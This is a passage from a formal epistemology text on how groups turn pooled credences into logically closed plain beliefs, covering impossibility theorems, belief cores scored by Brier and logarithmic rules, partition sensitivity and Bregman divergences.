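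Dorst argues that every proposition has a threshold for belief even if the values of beliefs cannot simply be added up, as when the value of one belief depends on what else the group believes. If beliefs are formed one at a time, adding the last proposition improves the set when it is true and worsens it when it is false, so believing it is again a bet with a threshold. The order in which we consider propositions should not affect what it is rational to believe, so the same must hold for every proposition.

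The argument assumes that adding a belief has the same value in every world where that belief is true. This assumption fails if a measure gives a true belief more value when the group's other beliefs are also true. The argument also assumes that the group may add any proposition without adding others, which defenders of closure deny.

### Accepting inconsistent beliefs

One response is to keep the threshold rule and accept that beliefs can be reasonable without being consistent. Littlejohn, in *Who Cares What You Accurately Believe?*, describes someone who memorises a phone book and then finds an errata slip for an error in it, with the part giving the error's location torn off. The person has good evidence for each entry and good evidence that some entry is wrong. If the book has 10,000 entries and one error, believing all of them and the slip yields 10,000 true beliefs and one false one.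 Suspending judgment on every entry would avoid the false belief but also lose 9,999 true ones.

If consistency is too strong a requirement, a weaker one is needed to separate acceptable sets of beliefs from unacceptable ones. Wang credits Easwaran and Branden Fitelson with replacing consistency with *probabilistic coherence*. A full set of answers is coherent in this sense if some probability function makes each answer more probable than not. The engineers' contradictory set is coherent because their pooled credence is such a function.

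Coherence is directly connected to accuracy. If a probability function makes every answer in a set more probable than not, then every other set of answers has more expected errors according to that function, so no other set can do at least as well in every world. Suppose the engineers announced that the wall is sound, that "if the wall is cracked, the dam leaks" is false, and that the dam leaks. The conditional is false only if the wall is cracked, so no probability function can make the first two answers both more probable than not. If the engineers had kept the first answer and reversed the other two, they would have made the same number of errors in three of the four possible worlds. In the fourth, where there is neither a crack nor a leak, their announcement contains two errors and the alternative contains none.

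Rachael Briggs, Fabrizio Cariani, Easwaran and Fitelson applied the weaker requirement to groups, and Wang reports that it avoids the discursive dilemma. When an odd number of voters each give consistent answers to every question, the shares of votes behave like probabilities. Majority voting accepts the propositions whose share is above one half, so it can produce a contradiction but not an incoherent set.

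Higher thresholds also rule out contradictions among small numbers of beliefs. If the penalty for a false belief is more than twice the reward for a true one, the threshold is above 2/3. The probabilities of error for any three beliefs then add up to less than 1, so all three are true in at least one world. More generally, a group that believes only what is more than (k − 1)/k probable never holds k or fewer beliefs that are jointly inconsistent. *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* uses this fact to show how threshold rules can secure consistency. For this, k must be at least the size of the largest *minimally inconsistent* set among the propositions at issue, meaning an inconsistent set that becomes consistent if we remove any one member. For the engineers' questions, that size is three.

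This restores consistency but not closure, which still fails for the engineers just above 2/3, as it did at 0.65. A separate dispute is whether a failure of closure is a fault in itself or only when it makes the group less accurate.

### What no separate verdicts can deliver

A group that insists on closure might hope for a cleverer rule that still takes the propositions one at a time. Several theorems show that such a rule allows the group to believe almost nothing. The basic result in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* concerns rules that turn a single credence function into beliefs, and it shows that four conditions clash:

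- The rule works for every credence function.
- The resulting beliefs are consistent and complete, where *complete* means that they include each proposition or its negation.
- Whether one believes a proposition depends only on the credence in that proposition. This is *independence*.
- If all the credences are already 0 or 1, the beliefs match them.

No rule satisfies all four when the propositions form a non-trivial algebra. An algebra contains the negation of each of its propositions and the conjunction of any two, and it is non-trivial if it contains more than one uncertain question. The engineers' sixteen propositions form such an algebra.

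The proof uses a result from voting theory. If such a rule existed, we could apply it to any committee whose members vote consistently on every proposition, by treating the share of votes for each proposition as a credence. This would give a voting method that meets four parallel conditions. A version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that any such method copies the votes of one member. But the shares do not show who voted for what, so the method cannot single anyone out.

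Completeness is too strong a requirement, since suspending judgment is not irrational. But replacing it with closure helps very little, because the one remaining rule is to believe only what has credence 1. Dietrich and List (2019), in *The relation between degrees of belief and binary beliefs*, also rule out letting a credence function permit several different sets of beliefs. If every permitted set is consistent and closed, then so is the set of propositions common to all of them. Assigning this common set to each credence function gives a rule for what one must believe, and the earlier result applies to that rule.

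A group could try to avoid these results by forming its beliefs directly from its members' credences, perhaps giving some members more say than others, instead of pooling first. Wang showed that this fails for algebras, and Wang and Kim then identified exactly which sets of questions it fails for. The rules they consider must work for all combinations of coherent individual credences and satisfy independence, so that the group's belief in X depends only on the members' credences in X. The group must also believe whatever every member is certain of and must not believe anything that every member is certain is false. Where they also require *anonymity*, swapping credences among members must not change the group's beliefs.

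| Required of the group's beliefs | Anonymity required? | Rules that survive | Exact condition on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | No | Oligarchies only | Path-connected and even-negatable |
| Closure | Yes | Believe only what every member is certain of | Negation-connected |
| Consistency and completeness | No | None | Blocked |

In an *oligarchy*, the group believes a proposition if and only if every member of a fixed subgroup gives it credence 1. Even an oligarchy of one is stricter than an ordinary dictatorship, because the dictator's credence of 0.99 is not enough. Under every possible oligarchy, the three engineers as a group believe only that there is no leak without a crack, and whatever follows from that. The exact condition in the first row holds for groups of at least three members.

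The conditions in the last column describe how closely the questions are logically connected. X *conditionally entails* Y if X and some other propositions on the list together entail Y, where those other propositions are consistent with X and also consistent with not-Y. A path is a chain of conditional entailments. The questions are *path-connected* if a path leads from every proposition to every other, *negation-connected* if a path leads from every proposition to its own negation, and *blocked* if at least one proposition has a path to its negation and a path back. They are *even-negatable* if some minimally inconsistent set becomes consistent when we negate an even number of its members.

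The engineers' three questions are not blocked, because there is a path from "cracked" to "not cracked" but no path back. Given the conditional, a crack implies a leak; a leak implies the conditional; and given that there is no leak, the conditional implies that there is no crack. A rule that meets all the requirements therefore exists, but it is undesirable. It starts from the default answers "not cracked", "if A then B" and "leaking", and changes an answer only if every engineer is certain that it is false. None of the engineers is certain that any of them is false, so the group would announce that the wall is leaking but not cracked, which every engineer considers impossible. This set of answers has 1.8 expected errors, the most of any consistent set in the table.

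This escape disappears if the engineers must also say whether the dam leaks *without* a crack, a possibility to which they all give credence 0. The questions then become path-connected and even-negatable, and all three theorems apply.

### Why a small doubt is enough

The core of the proof is easiest to see with one credence function on an algebra. Suppose the rule recommends believing a proposition with credence 0.8. By independence, this recommendation doesn't depend on the credences in other propositions, so we can choose those as we like.

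First, a credence of 0.8 must then be enough for believing any other proposition. Suppose X entails Y and both have credence 0.8. By closure, someone who believes X must believe Y. Someone who believes Y will also believe "X or not-Y", which has credence 1, and the two together entail X. Chains of such steps connect all the uncertain propositions. Any credence above 0.8 must be enough too, because a proposition at 0.8 can entail another with a higher credence.

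If two propositions each have credence 0.8 and are never false together, their conjunction is false with probability 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and has credence 0.6. Closure requires belief in the conjunction, so 0.6 must be enough for belief. Then 0.75 is enough too, since it is higher. But two propositions at 0.75 can have a conjunction at 0.5, and two at 0.5 can have a conjunction at 0, so the rule would recommend believing something that is certainly false. The same happens from any starting credence below 1, because each such conjunction doubles the probability of being false.

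Wang extends this argument to a group by applying it to one member's credence while keeping the others' at 1. If the group ever believes something of which Engineer 1 is not certain, it must also believe whatever Engineers 2 and 3 are certain of, even when Engineer 1 is certain that it is false. Suppose the same were true of each engineer. The group would then believe one proposition that only Engineer 1 rejects, another that only Engineer 2 rejects and a third that only Engineer 3 rejects. By closure it would also believe their conjunction, which all three are certain is false. So at least one engineer must have a veto, and those who have one are the oligarchs. Under anonymity, all three have a veto.

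### Deciding several propositions together

Both *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* and its sequel recommend giving up independence, because beliefs support one another and it is natural for the verdict on one proposition to depend on credences in others. A *premise-based* rule does this by applying a threshold to a few chosen propositions and deducing the rest. Its weakness is that the choice of premises can settle the outcome. With a threshold of 1/2, the engineers get three different reports from three pairs of premises:

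- From A and "if A then B", they deduce that the dam leaks, which has credence 0.3.
- From A and not-B, they deduce that the conditional is false, which has credence 0.4.
- From "if A then B" and not-B, they deduce that the wall is sound, which has credence 0.3.

Giving up independence also makes it easier to manipulate the result. Under the first choice of premises, Engineer 2, who thinks a leak unlikely, might understate their credence in the conditional and so prevent the group from announcing a leak. *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* plays down this danger for a single person's beliefs, but the danger matters again when several people supply the credences.

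Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory instead lets the threshold depend on the whole credence function. The threshold is the probability of a stable proposition, one whose probability stays above one half whatever one learns, as long as what one learns is consistent with it and has positive probability. This guarantees consistent and closed beliefs. For the engineers, though, the only stable propositions are those with credence 1, so they would believe no more than an oligarchy would. The proposition that the wall is cracked, which has credence 0.7, is not stable, because its probability would fall to exactly one half if they learned that the wall is either both cracked and leaking or neither.

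The Hamming rule is bolder if the group compares only consistent and closed sets. It then selects A, not-B and the denial of the conditional when the group counts errors on the original three questions. Every other closed set has more expected errors, even if the group may suspend judgment.

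## Minimising expected inaccuracy while keeping beliefs logically closed

A group that wants closed beliefs can start from a threshold rule and adjust the result. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, 2025) characterises the threshold beliefs that are already closed and shows how to close the others while changing as little as possible. Wang instead assumes consistency and closure from the start. The group compares only belief cores, the sets of worlds that its beliefs might leave open, and chooses a core with the lowest expected inaccuracy. Defining a core's inaccuracy is difficult because the Brier and logarithmic scores apply to credences, and a core contains no numbers.

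### Treating a belief core as a credence

Wang defines the inaccuracy of a core as the inaccuracy of the uniform distribution on it. If the core B contains k worlds, this distribution gives a credence of 1/k to each of them and 0 to every other world. Suppose the engineers believe that the wall is cracked and suspend judgment on the leak. Their core contains the two worlds with a crack, so they get the same score as someone who gives each of those worlds a credence of 1/2. If they also believed that the dam does not leak, they would get the same score as someone who is certain of a single world.

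The pairing does not imply that the engineers consider the two worlds equally likely. They could hold the same beliefs while giving one world 0.6 and the other 0.3, since many credence functions can lead to the same core. But the beliefs alone favour neither world, and only the uniform distribution over the core gives its worlds equal credence and all other worlds none.

One might still object that suspending judgment on a leak is different from giving it a credence of 1/2, since someone who has never thought about the leak and someone who has measured its chance at 0.6 both suspend judgment. The uniform distribution represents both in the same way. That is tolerable if the distribution is used only to score the beliefs, because the group keeps its pooled credence and uses it to calculate expected inaccuracy.

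### The suspension principle

The main argument for the pairing is what Wang calls the *suspension principle*. If a group's credence is uniform on a set of worlds B, its belief core should be exactly B. Suppose the engineers had ruled out a leak without a crack and given credence 1/3 to each of the other three worlds. They should then believe that there is no leak without a crack, because they are certain of it, but nothing stronger, because they have no more reason to exclude one of the three worlds than another.

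Every strictly proper score gives a rule that satisfies the principle. If the group's credence is already uniform on B, the group expects that credence to be less inaccurate than any other. That credence is also one of the candidates, so the rule selects it.

The principle applies only to uniform credences, so many rules satisfy it. One is Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly's camera shutter rule, which keeps every world whose probability is at least some fixed fraction of the most likely world's. A weighted version of the rule can violate the principle. Suppose three worlds are equally likely, but the group multiplies their probabilities by weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 before comparing them. If it keeps only the worlds whose weighted probability is at least a third of the highest, it excludes the third world without any evidence against it.

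The Hamming rule, as Dietrich and List define it, also violates the principle when it counts every proposition. With three equally likely worlds, there are eight propositions. The total difference from the credences is 8/3 for a core of one or two worlds and 3 for total suspension. The rule therefore permits any of the six one-world and two-world cores but excludes total suspension, which is the only option that treats the worlds alike.

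In the 1,000-ticket lottery, the principle forbids the belief that ticket 1 will lose, which defenders of threshold rules will find absurd. But a group that accepts closure can reject the principle only by choosing arbitrarily between equally likely worlds, as the Hamming rule does, because the only non-empty subset of B that treats all the worlds in B alike is B itself.

Another worry is that probabilities are rarely exactly equal, and a rule could satisfy the principle but behave strangely when they are almost equal. Suppose three worlds have probabilities of 0.335, 0.333 and 0.332. On Leitgeb's stability theory, the proposition that one of the first two worlds is actual counts as stable. A group that adopts the strongest stable proposition would therefore exclude the third world, even though it is only 0.001 less likely than the second. To rule out such jumps, Wang formulates a *strong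 suspension principle*, which requires that around each uniform credence there is a range of similar credences that lead to the same core.

### The Brier rule

The Brier score of a core takes only two values. If the true world is in B, the uniform distribution gives it 1/k instead of 1, and gives each of the other k − 1 worlds in B 1/k instead of 0. The inaccuracy is

(1 − 1/k)² + (k − 1)/k² = 1 − 1/k

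If the true world is outside B, the distribution gives it 0 instead of 1 and gives all k worlds in B 1/k instead of 0. The inaccuracy is then

1 + k/k² = 1 + 1/k

A core with one world therefore scores 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong. With two worlds the scores are 0.5 and 1.5. The group gains less from being right when its core is larger, but it also loses less from being wrong. Since the core contains the true world with probability P(B), its expected inaccuracy is

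P(B)(1 − 1/k) + (1 − P(B))(1 + 1/k) = 1 − (2P(B) − 1)/k

The group should therefore choose the core B with the greatest value of (2P(B) − 1)/k. Summing the squared errors over all propositions, instead of just the worlds, would multiply every score by the same number and leave the choice unchanged.

In an example of Wang's, three worlds have probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The first world alone has a value of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the first two together and 0.33 for all three, so the group believes that the first world is actual. The table gives the values for the engineers, using their linear pool.

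| Belief core | Pooled credence | Worlds | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A without B | 0.4 | 1 | −0.20 |
| Both worlds with a crack | 0.7 | 2 | 0.20 |
| The three worlds with non-zero credence | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| All four worlds | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The set of three worlds gives the lowest expected inaccuracy, so the engineers believe that there is no leak without a crack and suspend judgment on all three questions they were asked. This is also the most they could believe under an oligarchy or a threshold above 0.7.

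Under the Brier rule, Engineer 1, taken alone, believes that the wall is cracked. The two worlds with a crack have a total credence of 0.9 and a value of 0.4, which is higher than the 0.33 for all three live worlds. The group does not hold this belief, because pooling with two colleagues who disagree about the worlds spreads the credence more evenly.

A guarantee about probability follows from the formula. The core that contains all n worlds has a value of 1/n, so the winning core must have a value at least as high. Rearranging gives

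P(B) ≥ 1/2 + k/(2n)

Every proposition the group believes is true throughout B, so its probability is at least as high as B's and always above one half. Wang proves this bound and notes that the camera shutter rule does not guarantee it. If that rule keeps only worlds at least 1/1.2 times as probable as the most probable world, the engineers would keep only worlds with a credence of 0.333 or more. They would announce that the wall is cracked and the dam does not leak, although this combination has a credence of 0.4.

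The formula can also be interpreted graphically. If we draw each world's probability as a column and lower a horizontal line until the parts of the columns above it add up to one half, the core consists of the worlds whose columns rise above the line. This works because adding a world to a core increases the core's value only if the world's probability is greater than half that value. The core with the highest value therefore contains every world above that level and none below it. For the engineers, the line is at 1/6, and the columns of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 rise above it by 0.233, 0.133 and 0.133. A group therefore believes in a single world only if that world's probability exceeds every other world's by at least one half, with a tie when the difference is exactly one half.

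One limitation of scoring by worlds is that it gives no credit for near misses. Suppose the wall is cracked and the dam leaks. A report that the dam leaks but the wall is sound gets one of the three questions wrong, and a report that the wall is cracked but the dam does not leak gets two wrong. Each report names a single false world, so both have an inaccuracy of 2. Wang also allows a group to score only the propositions it cares about, and the two reports then have inaccuracies of 1 and 2.

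With this change, the engineers would still suspend judgment on all three questions, because no other core comes as close to their pooled credences as the one containing all three of their live worlds. The uniform distribution on those worlds gives 0.67 to a crack, 0.67 to the conditional and 0.33 to a leak, very close to the pooled credences of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3.

### The logarithmic rule

The logarithmic score makes the group much more cautious. If the true world is in B, the uniform distribution gives it probability 1/k, and the score is −ln(1/k), or ln k. If the true world is outside B, the distribution gives it probability 0, and the score is infinite.

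A core that excludes any world with non-zero probability therefore has infinite expected inaccuracy. Among the remaining cores, the smallest has the lowest score. The group's core is the set of all worlds with non-zero probability, so the group believes only propositions with probability 1. For probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the logarithmic core contains the first two worlds, while the Brier core contains only the first. The logarithmic core would be the same if the probabilities were 0.999999, 0.000001 and 0.

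For the engineers as a group, minimising either score gives the core with three worlds. Its expected logarithmic score is ln 3, or 1.10, compared with 1.39 for the core with four worlds and infinity for every other core. The two scores give different cores for Engineer 1, because the logarithmic core includes the world with neither a crack nor a leak, which has a credence of 0.1. Under the logarithmic score, Engineer 1 therefore suspends judgment on the crack despite being 90 per cent sure of it.

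Both scores are strictly proper, and both rules satisfy the suspension principle. But strict propriety does not determine how heavily a score penalises a credence of 0 in a truth. This matters more for beliefs than for credences, because a cautious forecaster can avoid giving 0 to anything uncertain, while on the uniform representation a group that believes anything informative must give 0 to some worlds.

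The logarithmic rule violates the strong suspension principle. When a group is certain of one world, its core contains only that world, but the smallest doubt adds another. The Brier rule satisfies the principle because the values of the cores change gradually as the probabilities change. A group might also reasonably treat betting and announcing beliefs as different tasks. Someone who put no money on the truth can be ruined by a single bet, which makes an infinite penalty plausible for credences in a betting problem. Mistakenly announcing that a wall is cracked is bad, but it doesn't seem to warrant an infinite penalty.

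If the group nevertheless uses the logarithmic rule, what it believes depends heavily on how it pools. With a linear pool, it believes only what every member with positive weight is certain of. With a geometric pool, any such member can rule out a world by giving it zero credence, so the group believes whatever follows from these members' combined certainties. If one such member is certain that the wall is cracked and another is certain that a crack would cause a leak, the geometric group believes that there is a leak. The linear group need not believe this or either of the two premises.

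### Rewarding informative beliefs

The two rules differ in how they weigh the risk of error against the value of holding informative beliefs. Wang studies this trade-off more generally by assigning gains and losses directly to belief cores.

The simplest assignment gives the group R points if the true world is in its core and takes away W points if it is not, whatever the size of the core. The expected result is

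P(B)R − (1 − P(B))W

This increases with P(B), so the core that contains every world is always optimal. A group that suspends judgment on everything uncertain is never wrong, and here it earns as many points as one that names the right world. So a group that cares only about avoiding falsehood in this sense has no reason to say anything informative.

Wang therefore defines *informativeness-sensitive utilities*, which make both the gain and the loss larger when the core is smaller. The group gains Rₖ if a core with k worlds contains the truth and loses Wₖ if it does not. Total suspension scores 0. The Brier score is a special case. If we measure each core's improvement over total suspension, the gain and loss are

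Rₖ = 1/k − 1/n

Wₖ = 1/k + 1/n

where n is again the number of worlds. The engineers have four worlds, so a core with one world gains 0.75 or loses 1.25. A core with two worlds gains 0.25 or loses 0.75.

Making the gains too large can be as bad as making them independent of size. Suppose there are two worlds, and naming the right one gains more than naming the wrong one loses. Picking either world then has a positive expected score even if they are equally likely, so the group never suspends judgment, not even about how a fair coin will land. If the loss is greater than the gain, suspending judgment is best for a range of credences. The group believes a world only when its probability is above W₁/(R₁ + W₁), the threshold from the score for separate propositions.

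With three worlds, comparing the gain and loss for a single world is no longer enough to tell whether a group satisfies the suspension principle. Cores with two worlds offer a compromise, so the group can satisfy the principle even if naming the right world gains more than naming the wrong one loses. But some combinations of gains and losses still violate it. If all three worlds are equally likely, a core with two of them is right two times out of three and beats total suspension when 2R₂ is greater than W₂. A core with one world beats total suspension when R₁ is greater than 2W₁. Wang leaves a full account of which utilities satisfy the principle to further research.

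The suspension principle allows groups to be bolder than the Brier rule does. Suppose the engineers keep the Brier gains and losses for other cores, but raise the gain for a core with two worlds from 0.25 to 0.5 and the loss from 0.75 to 0.8. These utilities still satisfy the principle. A pair of worlds with a total credence of 0.7 now has an expected result of 0.35 − 0.24 = 0.11, while the core with three worlds has a certain gain of 0.083, so the engineers should choose a pair.

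However, two such pairs exist, one containing the worlds with a crack and the other containing the live worlds without a leak. The engineers may therefore believe either that the wall is cracked or that the dam does not leak, but not both, because believing both would narrow their core to a single world with a credence of 0.4. The two beliefs are equally good by this measure, so the group would need some further reason to choose between them.

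### How the division into worlds changes the beliefs

The formulas for the Brier gains and losses contain n, the number of worlds, so the group must decide how to count them. The weather examples below test the Brier rule with calculations that do not come from Wang's work.

Suppose a forecasting panel gives rain a credence of 0.6 and distinguishes only "rain" from "dry". The core containing just rain has a value of 0.2 and total suspension has a value of 0.5, so the panel suspends judgment. It would need a credence above 0.75 to believe that it will rain.

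Now suppose the panel divides dry weather into ten kinds, such as sunny, cloudy and foggy, each with a credence of 0.04. Believing that it will rain still has a value of 0.2, but the value of total suspension has fallen to 1/11, or about 0.09. The best alternative to believing that it will rain is to leave open only rain and one kind of dry weather, which has a value of 0.14. So the panel now believes that it will rain, although its credence in rain has not changed.

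Dividing up the rainy world has the opposite effect. With only two worlds, rainy and dry, a panel with a credence of 0.8 in rain believes that it will rain. If the panel divides rain into ten equally likely kinds and leaves dry weather undivided, the core containing all the rainy worlds has a value of 0.06, which is lower than the 0.09 for total suspension, so the panel suspends judgment again. It would need a credence above 0.95 to believe that it will rain.

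In general, suppose r of the n worlds are rainy, the rainy worlds are as likely as one another, and so are the dry worlds. The panel believes it will rain if its credence is above 1/2 + r/(2n), which is the lower bound Wang proves. A proposition true in few worlds therefore needs a lower credence to be believed than one true in many.

The table shows how the balance of gains and losses from naming a single world changes with the number of worlds. The last column gives the credence in that world above which naming it is better than total suspension.

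| Worlds | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| 11 | 0.909 | 1.091 | 0.545 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.001 | 0.5005 |

With 1,000 worlds, a very small difference in expected inaccuracy can decide whether the group has an opinion on everything or on almost nothing. Suppose the first world has a probability of 0.501 and the others share the rest equally. The core containing only the first world has a value of 0.002 and an expected inaccuracy of 0.998, while total suspension has a value of 0.001 and an expected inaccuracy of 0.999. The group therefore believes that the first world is actual. This gives it an opinion on every question that the worlds settle, with an almost even chance that the first world is not actual. If the first world's probability were 0.5004, the group would suspend judgment on everything uncertain.

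Defenders of partition-relative belief, the view that what someone believes depends on how they divide the possibilities, can reply that different divisions represent different questions. If the question is whether it will rain, dry weather is a serious alternative, with a probability of 0.4. But rain is fifteen times as likely as any other answer when the question is which of eleven kinds of weather to expect, so "rain" seems a sensible answer. Dorst's example of Steve and his 480 lottery tickets has a similar appeal. The Brier rule supports the comparison with rain only partly, because Steve will probably lose and the rule never recommends believing anything less likely than not.

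Leitgeb accepts a dependence of this kind in his own theory. Dietrich and List quote his description of it as "a strong form of sensitivity of belief to context". If rain has a probability of 0.6 and the panel considers only two worlds, the proposition that it will rain is stable. It is no longer stable if the panel divides rain into two kinds with a probability of 0.3 each, because learning that the weather will be either dry or the first kind of rain would lower the panel's credence in rain to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

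The impossibility theorems give the defenders some support, since they show that under closed rules, belief in a proposition must depend on more than the credence in that proposition. But they do not show that dividing dry weather into more kinds should make anyone more willing to believe it will rain.

If the panel also considers a fair coin toss unrelated to the weather, every world splits into two equal halves, and the Brier rule gives the same beliefs about the weather as before. A biased coin can change those beliefs. Suppose rain has a credence of 0.76 and the coin has a 0.9 chance of landing heads. If the panel considers the two questions separately, it believes that it will rain and that the coin will land heads. If it considers them together, "rain and heads" has a credence of 0.684 and a value of 0.37, while the core that includes only heads and leaves the weather open has a credence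 of 0.9 and a value of 0.4. The panel therefore believes that the coin will land heads and suspends judgment on rain.

This case is harder to defend as a change of question, because the coin adds no new alternative to rain. The belief in rain disappears because closure would commit the panel to the conjunction of its two beliefs, which is riskier than either. The panel could avoid this by requiring closure only among the answers to a single question. It could then believe both that it will rain and that the coin will land heads without having to believe the conjunction, unless it also asked about that. But its beliefs would no longer have to include everything that follows from them together.

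This dependence is more troubling for a group than for an individual, because whoever draws up the list of possibilities can influence what the group announces without changing anyone's credences, much as whoever chooses the premises can under a premise-based rule. Settling the list before the members report their credences would limit this power, but a public told only that the panel expects rain would still not know whether the panel had considered two kinds of weather or eleven.

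Dietrich and List discuss an alternative that does not count worlds. It permits any consistent, logically closed set of beliefs that includes everything certain and has a joint credence above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.55, the panel may believe that it will rain at a credence of 0.6, however it divides the weather into worlds. But it may also suspend judgment, since the rule doesn't reward informative beliefs. Dietrich and List suggest requiring the group to believe as much as the threshold allows, but this again makes its beliefs depend on how it divides the weather. If the panel divides rain into two kinds with a credence of 0.3 each, it may exclude one kind and leave open the other kind and dry weather, which have a joint credence of 0.7. It then doesn't have to believe that it will rain, though it would with only two worlds, rain and dry weather.

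## Why the beliefs nearest the credence are also those expected to be nearest the truth

The Brier and logarithmic rules choose a belief core by its expected inaccuracy. A group might instead want plain beliefs that resemble its pooled credence as closely as possible. Wang and Kim (2024), in *Credence and Belief*, defend each aim separately. Plain beliefs simplify a credence, and a group whose beliefs differ greatly from its credence will find it hard to act consistently. If the credence sums up the group's evidence, staying close to it also pursues the truth indirectly. Minimising expected inaccuracy pursues the truth as directly as a group can without knowing it.

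Staying close to the credence can conflict with getting close to the truth. Suppose a forecasting panel has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in dry weather, and measures distance in a straight line. Suspending judgment corresponds to the point (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.14 from the panel's credence, while believing that it will rain corresponds to (1, 0), which is 0.57 away. But the belief in rain has an expected distance from the truth of 0.57, since it is 0 away if it rains and 1.41 away if it doesn't, whereas suspending judgment is 0.71 away in either case. So a panel that wanted to be accurate would believe that it will rain, even though suspending judgment is closer to its credence.

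If the panel squares the distances, the conflict disappears. The expected squared distance from the truth is now 0.5 for suspending judgment and 0.8 for believing in rain, so suspending is expected to be nearer the truth as well as being nearer the credence. Squared distance belongs to a family of measures for which the beliefs nearest the credence are always those expected to be nearest the truth.

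### The gap between a curve and its tangent

Take a smooth curve φ that is strictly convex, meaning that it bends upwards everywhere, and draw its tangent at a point y. The curve lies above the tangent everywhere except at y. The *Bregman divergence* from x to y is the height of the gap at x:

d(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − φ′(y)(x − y)

where φ′(y) is the slope at y. If φ(x) is x², the slope is 2y, and the gap simplifies to (x − y)². For example, the tangent at 0.5 has a height of 0.55 above 0.8, where the curve has a height of 0.64. The gap is 0.09, or 0.3².

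If φ(x) is x ln x − x, its slope at y is ln y and the gap is x ln(x/y) − x + y. The gap is 0.076 from 0.8 to 0.5 but 0.065 from 0.5 to 0.8, so the order matters. Pettigrew notes that squared distance is the only symmetric measure of this kind.

To compare two credence functions p and q, we add up the gaps for all the worlds. The first curve gives the sum of the squared differences. The second gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

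Σ p(w) ln(p(w)/q(w))

because the leftover terms, −p(w) + q(w), add up to zero when both functions sum to 1. More generally, we can start from any strictly convex function Φ of the whole list of probabilities, even one that is not a sum of separate curves. The divergence is then

D(p, q) = Φ(p) − Φ(q) − ∇Φ(q) · (p − q)

Here ∇Φ(q) is the list of slopes of Φ at q, one for each world, and the dot means that we multiply matching entries and add the results.

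### Why both searches end at the same beliefs

Let t stand for the truth written as a credence function, with 1 for the actual world and 0 for every other. The inaccuracy of q is then D(t, q). For squared distance this is the Brier score, and for the Kullback–Leibler divergence it is the logarithmic score, since only the actual world contributes to the sum. Let E stand for an average over the possible worlds, weighted by the group's credence p. The key identity is

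D(p, q) = E[D(t, q)] − E[D(t, p)]

To prove it, we first write out the inaccuracy of q at one world:

D(t, q) = Φ(t) − Φ(q) − ∇Φ(q) · (t − q)

Now we average over worlds. The average of t is p itself, because each world contributes its own probability to its own entry and nothing to the others. Hence

E[D(t, q)] = E[Φ(t)] − Φ(q) − ∇Φ(q) · (p − q)

The same formula with p in place of q has a last term of zero, because p − p is zero:

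E[D(t, p)] = E[Φ(t)] − Φ(p)

Subtracting the second result from the first cancels E[Φ(t)] and leaves Φ(p) − Φ(q) − ∇Φ(q) · (p − q), which is D(p, q).

A group choosing a core keeps p fixed and tries the uniform distribution on each core as q. The term E[D(t, p)] doesn't contain q, so it adds the same amount to every core's score and cannot change which core ranks first. The table shows this for three worlds with credences of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

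| Belief core | Squared distance from credence | Expected Brier score | Kullback–Leibler divergence from credence | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 0.08 | 0.40 | ∞ | ∞ |
| First and second | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| All three | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.598 | 1.099 |
| First and third | 0.38 | 0.70 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Second and third | 0.98 | 1.30 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Second world | 1.28 | 1.60 | ∞ | ∞ |
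| Third world | 1.68 | 2.00 | ∞ | ∞ |

Each expected Brier score is 0.32 higher than the squared distance beside it, and each finite logarithmic score is 0.500 higher than the divergence beside it. These constants are the credence's own expected inaccuracy, calculated from its own probabilities. They measure the uncertainty the group would still have if it announced its exact probabilities. The squared distance or divergence is the extra expected inaccuracy from announcing plain beliefs instead. For the three dam engineers, who suspend judgment on all three questions under the Brier rule, the expected score of 0.667 consists of 0.66 from uncertainty and only 0.007 from announcing plain beliefs.

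The step in which t averages to p connects the identity to a general result about prediction. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* shows that when a Bregman divergence measures the error, the best prediction of an unknown quantity is its expected value. Here the unknown quantity is t and its expected value is p, so the engineers would do best, judged by their own credence, to announce p. If they must announce plain beliefs, they should choose the ones nearest to p.

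### From divergences to scores and back

Wang and Kim prove the equivalence in both directions. Any rule that picks the core with the smallest Bregman divergence from the credence p also minimises expected inaccuracy, if we measure a core's inaccuracy by its divergence from the truth. This score is strictly proper because, by the identity, the group expects any other credence q to be more inaccurate than p by exactly D(p, q), which is positive.

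Conversely, every continuous strictly proper score comes from a Bregman divergence. Let I(w, q) be the inaccuracy of q at world w, and let Φ(p) be minus the inaccuracy that p expects of itself. Now keep q fixed and consider −E[I(w, q)] as p varies. This is an average of fixed numbers with p as the weights, so its graph is flat, like a sheet of glass. It touches the graph of Φ where p equals q. Everywhere else it lies below, because strict propriety means that p expects q to be more inaccurate than p. The sheet is therefore the tangent to Φ at q, and the gap above it is

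E[I(w, q)] − E[I(w, p)]

This construction gives Φ(p) = Σ p(w)² − 1 for the Brier score and Φ(p) = Σ p(w) ln p(w) for the logarithmic score. Apart from constants, these are the functions we started from.

Statisticians have studied the link between proper scores and Bregman divergences for decades. Wang and Kim apply this link to plain beliefs, for which they had to change the definition of the divergence.

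### Belief cores at the boundary

The proof assumes that Φ has a slope at q. But the uniform distribution on a core gives 0 to every world outside the core, so unless the core contains every world, it lies on the boundary of the set of probability functions, where the slope may be infinite. For example, the curve x ln x − x becomes steeper without limit as x approaches 0. The usual definitions either keep q away from the boundary, which leaves out most belief cores, or exclude infinite values, which leaves out the logarithmic score.

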